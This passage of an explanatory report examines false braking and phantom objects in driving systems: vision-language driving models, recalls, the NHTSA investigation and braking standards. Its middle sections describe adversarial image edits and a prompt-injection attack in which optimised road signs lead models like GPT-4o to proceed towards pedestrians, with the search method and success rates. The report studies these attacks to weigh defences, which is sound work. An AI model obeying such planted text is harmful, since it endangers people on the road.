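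The braking threshold also depends on the object's class. If the software classifies the person with antler-like hands as a small animal with full confidence, the threshold rises from 1% to 20%, and the car becomes less likely to brake for a person. A safer planner would account for uncertainty in the label. With a 10% chance that the "animal" is a person, the average harm from a miss is 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.5, and the threshold falls to about 7%.

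## Driving models that read text and describe the scene, 2024–2026

The braking rules in the previous section need a list of objects, each with a class and a probability. Some newer driving systems, including those built on vision-language models, never produce such a list. Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text as output. They can describe the road and propose an action, combining the work of a detector and a planner. They can also read, so a written sign can influence the car in ways that were impossible with a detector alone.

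### One model from camera to command

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model as

y = f_l(f_v(I₁, …, I_N), f_t(p)).

The vision encoder f_v turns the camera images I₁ to I_N into numbers, and the text encoder f_t does the same for the prompt p, which sets the task. The language model f_l combines the two and produces an answer y, such as "brake", which other software converts into control signals.

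DriveLM, a 2024 system that the team attacked, uses six images, three taken facing forward and three facing back. It prompts the model with a series of questions, such as what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian, and uses the answers to choose an action.

In the older design, the planner receives bounding boxes, object classes and confidence scores. The words on a handwritten "road closed" notice reach it only if the detector has a class for that notice. In a vision-language model, any text the camera can resolve may affect the decision.

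The same flexibility could help with the person holding their hands like antlers. A detector has to choose between "person" and "deer". A vision-language model could describe a person imitating a deer, but it could also wrongly report a deer.

Not every end-to-end system uses language. Those that turn images directly into driving commands, as Miller says Tesla's does, give no description to check.

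### Recognising a phantom without an object list

In an end-to-end system, a phantom object is an absent object that the model describes, or that changes the car's driving as a real one would. A description is easy to check against the scene, but it may depend little on the camera image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. Some of its 17 conditions corrupt the images, and one removes them. If a model reports a pedestrian when it receives no image, its answer is based on what roads usually contain.

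The with-and-without comparison suggested earlier for gestures and gravestones is more informative, and it needs no object list:

effect = P(brake | cause present) − P(brake | cause removed)

Suppose a car brakes in 17 of 20 runs past a poster of a pedestrian and in 3 of 20 runs past a blank poster. The picture raises the braking rate by 70 percentage points, from 15% to 85%, so it causes most of the braking. But the car might be reacting to the poster's colours rather than to a phantom pedestrian. Replacing the pedestrian with a tree in the same colours would help tell which. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because it is also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the braking command.

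*ReasonBreak* (2026) tested driving models with corrupted text in closed loop, where each command affected what the model received next, and found that the error in a planned path does not fully capture the danger. One of the models, Alpamayo 1.5, often left the road even without an attack, so a study that reported only the attacked runs would have wrongly attributed some of the model's ordinary failures to the attack.

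### Reports of absent objects

Vision-language models can report absent objects without any attack, an error known as hallucination. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) asked three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and LLaVA, to list the road users and traffic lights in images from nuScenes. It compared their lists with manual labels and calculated a ratio for each image:

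r = H / |G ∪ L|

G is the set of labelled objects, L is the model's list, and H is the number of errors. These include listed objects that are not there, missed objects and wrong counts, so the ratio r does not measure phantoms alone. If the road contains only a car and the model lists a car, a bicycle and a pedestrian, r is 2/3 because two of the listed objects are phantoms. If all three are there and the model lists only the car, r is also 2/3, but the model has missed two objects and listed no phantoms.

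The prompt also told the models to leave out pedestrians on the pavement. If the annotators followed the same rule, listing a real person on the pavement would count as a hallucination.

*ADVEDM* (2025) made models respond to absent objects deliberately. The attacker chooses an area of background in a road image and generates a separate picture of the object to add. Software then changes the road image slightly to minimise

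w₁L_cls + w₂L_p + w₃L_fix.

- L_cls falls as the encoder's summary of the whole image moves towards a blend of the scene and the added object.
- L_p falls as the encoder's output for the chosen area comes to resemble its output for the object.
- L_fix falls as the output for the rest of the image stays closer to the original.
- The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

The last part matters because earlier attacks disturbed the whole scene, and the models often returned an error message instead of a driving decision. The attacker needs the vision encoder but not the language model. This is realistic because developers often reuse published encoders.

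The experiment used 100 images from each of two driving datasets and four models, including Dolphins, which is designed for driving. An attack counted as successful if the model's decision fitted the added object. The average success rates were 71.5% and 76.3%, and for Dolphins they were 79% and 82%. Three older attacks averaged only 14.3% to 19.5%, which suggests a general disturbance rarely produces a decision that fits the added object by chance.

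This is the clearest evidence that a phantom object can change a vision-language driving model's decision, but it comes from a digital attack on single images, with no car involved. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) noted that attacks on these models were still largely digital.

*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) found that models such as Qwen-VL and NVILA resisted attacks on vehicle perception much better than conventional networks did, even without training on altered images. This finding is compatible with the *ADVEDM* result, because attacks often transfer poorly between networks and *ADVEDM* designed its changes for the target model's encoder.

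### How to find words that a model obeys

An attacker who uses words does not need the encoder. In a prompt injection attack, text from an outsider overrides a model's intended instructions. According to UC Santa Cruz (2026), people had thought of this as a purely digital problem. Burbano and colleagues, most of them at the university, put the text on signs in the camera's view.

They assumed a black-box attacker who knows the system's prompt and can test signs on the model beforehand. The attacker looks for the sign π that works in as many images as possible:

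maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Here g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, f is the model, and yᵢ is the command the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that command and 0 otherwise. Using many images favours a sign that still works when the view changes, as with the optimised stop-sign stickers.

The search has two stages because there are too many possible phrases to test with every colour. In the first stage, another language model suggests short commands, software scores each one on a high-contrast sign, and the language model uses the scores to suggest better ones. This produces a list of about ten phrases. In the second stage, an optimiser samples combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps those that work best, and draws later samples from similar combinations.

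A sign's appearance can decide whether the model obeys it. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, GPT-4o ignored a sign reading "Proceed" but obeyed the same word in different colours. In tests of signs meant to make the car proceed, the phrases in plain colours worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time, and the full search raised this to 84%. A random phrase from the list with optimised colours worked 58% of the time. Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than appearance. Their drone experiments strongly support this, but the difference in the driving tests is small.

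Written signs also worked better than an abstract pattern in a drone-landing test, although the two attacks targeted different models. The signs succeeded about 73% of the time on GPT-4o. On LLaVA, the pattern succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% of the time when it covered 64%.

### What the 81.8% counts

On the images used in the search, the signs made DriveLM with GPT-4o give the attacker's command 81.8% of the time. With InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download, the rate was 54.7%. These rates are based on single nuScenes images with a sign inserted digitally, so they do not measure collisions. The target commands also included stopping and turning. A sign that stops a car on a clear road would cause phantom braking without a phantom object, but the average does not show how often the "stop" signs worked.

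Burbano and colleagues also tested the signs on new images and on a miniature car. A second miniature vehicle blocked the car's path, so the right command was to stop. The printed sign was meant to make the model proceed instead.

| Test | Model | Attacker's command without a sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
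| Miniature car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Miniature car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Miniature car, sign at the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Miniature car, sign at the side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The attack's success rate against InternVL2.5 overstates the sign's effect. On the new driving images, the model gave the attacker's command a third of the time with no sign present, and the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. Even that increase is uncertain, because the published margins on the two rates are about 15 points each. For GPT-4o, the increase was about 80 points.

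The miniature-car rates come from photographs taken by the car's camera in different positions and lighting. They show that a printed sign still works after a real camera has recorded it, but they are not collision rates. The comparison photographs contained no sign. A blank sign, or one with irrelevant words, would have been a better control.

Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition. However, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that GPT-5 usually left text in images out of its plans, even though it could read it. In one comparison, it followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. A driving model that behaved like this would resist a malicious sign but might also ignore a real "road closed" notice.

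In the same study, GPT-4o followed only 7.8% of plain misleading instructions, far below its rate in the driving tests. The tasks help to explain the gap, because Chang and colleagues gave the model an explicit user command that conflicted with the text in the image, whereas in DriveLM it is only asked what the car should do. The signs for DriveLM had also been optimised. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither rate necessarily holds for current models.

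### Obeying a sign or misidentifying a car

The written signs sometimes made a model misidentify an object and sometimes led it to an unsafe driving decision without such a mistake. In the miniature-car test, GPT-4o's answer mentioned the vehicle ahead and a possible collision, but still directed the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. In a DriveLM scene, the model still identified the pedestrians on the crossing but chose to turn left towards them. In another example, it followed the attacker's sign despite a real stop sign.

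These errors were about who has authority to direct traffic, like obeying a hand signal from someone who has none. Better pedestrian detection would not prevent them, because the model had already detected the pedestrians. Errors about authority are sometimes hard to distinguish from detection errors, though. The model's explanation for one left turn referred to a traffic signal, so it may have misidentified the attacker's sign as an official one.

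The other effect appeared in CloudTrack, a system that helps drones follow vehicles. A detector first finds the cars in an image, and a vision-language model then checks which one fits a description. When the task was to find a Santa Cruz police car, lettering on an ordinary car made the model identify it as one. On new images, GPT-4o made this mistake 91.0% of the time with the lettering and 0% without it, while InternVL2.5 made it 66.5% of the time with the lettering and 15% without it.

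The car was real, so this was a classification error. A driving model that made the same mistake might give way to the car unnecessarily, but CloudTrack does not drive, and the experiment did not test this. Besides reading the lettering, a driving model could check for emergency lights and the usual markings. Ignoring all lettering would be a poor solution, since it is one of the main ways to recognise a genuine police car.

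Burbano and colleagues tested general-purpose models without special training for driving, and did not test any deployed car. A production car might also have separate emergency braking that a written sign could not affect. Their results show a weakness in a possible design for driving systems, but not that a sign can take control of a car now on sale.

### Tested defences

*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses hallucinated objects by having several models describe the same scene and ranking the descriptions by how likely they are to contain false details. The ranking needs only the descriptions, not a labelled answer. On nuScenes, the method selected a description without hallucinations 87% of the time, a reported improvement of 19% over unfiltered descriptions. It also took 51% to 67% less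 time than having the models debate the answer.

Comparing different models' descriptions, like comparing camera and lidar data, helps less when the sources tend to make the same errors. If every model mistakes the people in a bus advertisement for pedestrians, the descriptions will agree and the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

Malicious signs need a different defence, because the text really is there. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters and further training but test neither. They argue that a car cannot rely only on signs whose author has been verified, because on a public road it has to respond to people and instructions that nobody could have registered in advance.

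Chang and colleagues tested a defence that calls the model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's instruction and classifies them as a legitimate warning or a distraction. The third plans the action, following them if they were classified as a legitimate warning and ignoring them otherwise.

Across seven models, the new defence reduced the average success rate of plain misleading text to 2.46%, while most models still followed more than 95% of helpful instructions. In the GPT-4o tests, a simpler filter that removed all embedded instructions stopped every misleading one, but also every helpful one. The new defence was much less effective against calculated changes to the pixels. On a model from the Qwen family, it reduced the success rate of one such attack from 94% to 56%, whereas ordinary JPEG compression reduced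 it to under 4%.

Those figures come from image editing and from tasks such as moving household objects. For driving, Chang and colleagues show only two examples on edited street scenes, too few to estimate an error rate. In one, a billboard displayed an instruction to turn right. The unprotected model followed it, while the protected one continued ahead as instructed. In the other, the unprotected model drove past a "road closed" sign, while the protected one stopped.

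Making three calls in sequence also adds delay. If each took 0.4 seconds (an invented figure), a car at 60 km/h would travel 20 metres before reaching a decision, compared with 7 metres for a single call. Chang and colleagues suggest using smaller, faster models for the first two steps.

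## Recalls, investigations and tests for false alarms, 2021–2026

Regulators usually start with a driver's report that the car braked and have to work out why, whereas researchers who create phantoms know what they put in front of the car. The two best-documented American cases involve Tesla. Tesla found the cause of one within a day, but four years of investigation did not fully explain the other.

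### The 2021 recall

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners trying an early version of Full Self-Driving. By the next morning, some were reporting false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives the number of vehicles covered by the recall as 11,704, while the recall notice reproduced in Justia's *Tesla Model Y 2021* gives 11,728.

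The update had broken the communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks that processed video on one chip then ran less consistently, and the software sometimes calculated "negative" velocities for other vehicles. Tesla doesn't explain the term, but it presumably means that a vehicle seemed to be coming towards the car. For example, there is no reason to brake for a vehicle driving 30 metres ahead at the same speed, but if the software calculates that the gap is closing at 20 metres a second, a collision will seem 1.5 seconds away.

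These were false alarms without a phantom object, because the other vehicle was real and only its motion was wrong.

On the Sunday, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the warnings and emergency braking or went back to older software. Switching the functions off stopped the false alarms but briefly left some owners without emergency braking for real collisions. Tesla began sending out a corrected version on the Monday, and by 29 October all but 17 vehicles had it or a later one. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Its engineers could fix the fault so quickly because they could reproduce it at will, which is rarely possible when one driver has encountered a phantom object only once on a motorway.

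### The phantom-braking investigation

NHTSA's investigation covered cars slowing unexpectedly while their adaptive cruise control was on, including when drivers used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Emergency braking is a separate function in these cars and comes with a warning sound and message.

According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the agency had 354 complaints from the previous nine months when it opened the case on 16 February 2022. It estimated that 416,000 vehicles were involved, all Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. In a letter to Tesla that May, NHTSA (2022) put the number of complaints at 758.

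NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), covers 695,000 vehicles and lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, with some overlap between the two. It lists no crashes, injuries or deaths.

Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software in February and March 2022 that addressed parts of the problem. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of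 2026.

The agency gave the low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and it can take further action.

### What the complaints cannot count

The number of reports depends on more than how often cars brake:

reports = miles driven × braking events per mile × share of events reported

NHTSA published only the number of complaints. If publicity triples the share of drivers who report an event, complaints triple even if the cars behave as before. Publicity may have increased reporting here. The agency received about 400 complaints in the 11 weeks after it opened its investigation, more than in the previous nine months, although Tesla was already sending out fixes. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around public events such as the 2021 recall and the opening of the investigation.

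NHTSA received about one complaint for every 590 vehicles, while there was about one Tesla report for every 27. Neither figure measures how often phantom braking happens, because one driver can report many events and most drivers may report none.

It's even less clear how many of the events involved a phantom object. The car may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there, but it may also have misjudged the speed of a real car, mistaken a vehicle in the next lane for one in its own, or slowed for a wrong speed limit. These errors feel much the same to the driver. The closing summary doesn't break the events down by cause, so phantom objects could have caused almost none of them or most of them.

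The software may have mistaken shadows for obstacles. But people often use cruise control on open roads in good weather, where shadows are common anyway. To show that shadows caused the braking, investigators would need to know how often the same cars drove over similar shadows without slowing. The change to cameras alone may also have contributed, since radar could have rejected some phantoms that cameras detected. But Tesla had also rewritten the software that relied on radar, and that could explain the braking instead.

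NHTSA opened a smaller investigation in May 2023 after 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked automatically with no obstacle in the road, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. Some trucks stopped completely in a travel lane, a worse outcome than the Tesla complaints describe. The investigation remains open.

### Driving over a steel plate

A regulator can also test for false alarms before a car goes on sale. The US standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks, FMVSS 127, includes two such tests. In one, the car passes between two stationary vehicles standing outside its path, as 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes. The other uses a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. Metal reflects radar strongly, but a car can safely drive over the plate. The test runs as follows:

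1. Engineers fix the plate flat on a dry, level track, in the middle of the car's path. It is 3.7 metres long, 2.4 metres wide and 25 millimetres thick.
2. They drive the car for at least a minute at 10 km/h or more so that the braking system can initialise. They may set the cruise control in any available way.
3. The driver approaches the plate at a steady 80 km/h. The measured approach begins five seconds away, at a distance of 111 metres.
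4. Instruments record the car's deceleration as it nears the plate. In another version, the driver also brakes, to check whether the system adds to the driver's own braking.
5. The car fails if automatic braking raises the peak deceleration by 0.25 g or more above what the driver's braking would produce.

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets the limit in the last step at about 2.5 metres per second squared (0.25 g), so it allows some unnecessary braking. Losing 10 mph over three seconds, the mildest slowdown in the typical Tesla complaint, averages only 0.15 g and could pass if the peak stayed low. Losing 20 mph in one second averages about 0.9 g and would fail.

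The track is also far simpler than the roads where drivers report false alarms. The standard rules out rain, fog, overhead structures, and stationary objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path unless they are part of the test. The truck drivers quoted by Land Line blamed false braking on overpass shadows and on guardrails in curves. The track would have neither of these, nor any posters or projections.

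A short test rarely finds errors it isn't designed to provoke. If a car brakes for nothing once in every 10,000 kilometres, the chance that it will do so in a given 111-metre stretch is about one in 90,000. Passing the plate test usefully shows that the car tolerates steel plates, but it reveals little about the car's overall rate of false alarms.

The same standard requires cars to brake for a pedestrian mannequin, so a carmaker could not meet it with software that rejected everything except living people. But the mannequin has a solid body, so a car could ignore flat pictures, such as a person on a billboard, and still pass.

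### Why the American deadline may move

The standard still applies to most cars built from 1 September 2029, and to small manufacturers' cars built from 1 September 2030. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main date to 1 September 2031, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports. The date for small manufacturers would become 1 September 2032. The extension takes effect only if the agency adopts it, though some coverage treated it as settled.

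NHTSA cited preliminary tests in which emergency braking on 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The agency had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

Carmakers object to the standard partly because of false alarms. The head of their association warned that cars built to the current standard would behave unpredictably and erratically, according to a Reuters report translated in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The group particularly objects to the requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h. Carmakers went to court over the standard in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court has put the case on hold while the government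 reviews the rule.

Needless braking is more likely at higher speeds because the system has to decide earlier, on weaker evidence. To stop in time, a car that slows by 8 metres per second squared has to start braking about 0.7 seconds before impact at 40 km/h, but 1.7 seconds before impact at 100 km/h. At the higher speed, the object is still 48 metres away when braking has to start, and the driver might be planning to steer round it. The standard also prevents most owners from switching the system off, so a driver who gets frequent false alarms would be stuck with them.

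The standard wouldn't necessarily make cars erratic, since it also limits false braking and better sensors could reduce both kinds of error. But its two false-alarm tests are so narrow that a carmaker could pass them with a system that still annoyed drivers on ordinary roads.

### The UN's scenarios

UN Regulation 152, which EU and other countries apply to new cars, requires manufacturers to minimise false warnings and to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent. The authority that approves the car assesses this using a set of false-reaction scenarios. The regulation has no equivalent of the 0.25 g limit.

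The regulation came into force on 22 January 2020. According to a summary of a Japanese proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation's first scenarios came from the rule for heavy vehicles on major roads, and nobody had checked that they suited cars in towns. Japan also questioned the provision that a system "shall not" warn when there is no imminent risk. An absolute ban is hard to meet because a car may have to warn the driver before a collision is certain.

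Revised scenarios took effect on 30 September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020). In one, the car turns at a junction in front of an oncoming vehicle that has stopped to make its own turn. For a moment, that vehicle is straight ahead, but the car will not hit it. This scenario is closer to everyday driving than a test with a steel plate, but it checks whether the software predicts the car's path correctly, not whether it can tell a picture from a real object.

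The EU has required all new cars to have emergency braking that responds to other vehicles since July 2024 and to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

### One billboard, two standards

Carmakers divide the work of preventing false detections between safety and security. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, such as a detector mistaking a gravestone for a person. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering, and UN Regulation 155 makes a certified cybersecurity management system a condition of approval in countries that apply the regulation. Software faults like the one behind the 2021 recall fall under a third standard, ISO 26262.

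If a car brakes for a life-size picture of a person on a billboard, the standard that applies depends on how the picture got there.

| Origin of the picture | Main standard | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| A shop puts up an ordinary advertisement | ISO 21448 | The carmaker's safety engineers |
| A hacker inserts a pedestrian into an electronic billboard | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | The carmaker's security engineers, and the billboard's operator, who has to secure the screen |
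| Someone rents the billboard lawfully in order to stop cars | No clear division | The carmaker, with both teams involved |

The safety engineers would treat the picture in the shop's advertisement as a triggering condition, a feature of the scene that sets off hazardous behaviour. They would estimate how often cars encounter such pictures and how hard the cars brake. They could then change the software, for instance to check whether the "person" is part of a large flat surface, and test it again. ISO 21448 allows some risk to remain if the carmaker shows that it is acceptable.

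Showing that dangerous false stops are rare takes a lot of driving. Suppose a carmaker will accept one per million kilometres. If such stops happen independently at exactly that rate, the chance of driving d million kilometres without one is e⁻ᵈ. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 3 million kilometres without a dangerous false stop before the carmaker could claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was lower. Any substantial change to the software might invalidate much of that evidence.

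Security engineers would ask how much harm an attacker could do and how easily. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they can judge ease by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the system that an attack requires. Showing an ordinary picture on a billboard requires no knowledge of the detector, so it should rate as easier than a synchronised laser attack on lidar. Breaking into the billboard would add some difficulty, but an attacker could rent it instead.

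The same picture can therefore be an acceptable safety risk and an unacceptable security risk. A car might brake for it only at dusk and from one lane, a combination that occurs by chance once in 10 million kilometres. An attacker who learns of it can choose the road and the hour and trigger the braking every evening, so the average over normal driving no longer measures the danger.

The car's cameras record the same light whatever the billboard's owner intended, and the same software improvement could solve the problem in all three cases. If the safety team calls a false detection an attack and the security team calls it a detection error, each may leave it to the other. A carmaker therefore needs one person responsible for false detections, whatever their cause.

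### Rules for cars that drive themselves

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver is ready to take over (Level 3). It includes a direct test for false alarms, in which the car must not brake without reason for something it can drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Like the American plate, these are real objects that pose no danger.

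A UN working party has since drafted a broader global regulation for automated driving, and the United States was inviting comments on it in February 2026, according to APTA's *Notice and request for comments on a proposed Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft relies heavily on a safety case, in which the manufacturer uses evidence to argue that its system is safe enough. Needless braking would belong in the safety case, but the draft doesn't appear to set a maximum rate of false detections.

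Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers would not brake hard for a bus advertisement, so a car that often did so could have trouble meeting the standard. The Act sets no limit on phantom detections and leaves the detail to the principles and to the authorisation of each vehicle.

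None of these rules appears to require a test with a projected pedestrian, an adversarial poster or false lidar pulses. UN Regulation 155 comes closest, because it requires manufacturers to test whether their security measures work. But they choose which attacks to test based on their own risk assessments, so a manufacturer that rates roadside pictures as unlikely or harmless may never test for them.
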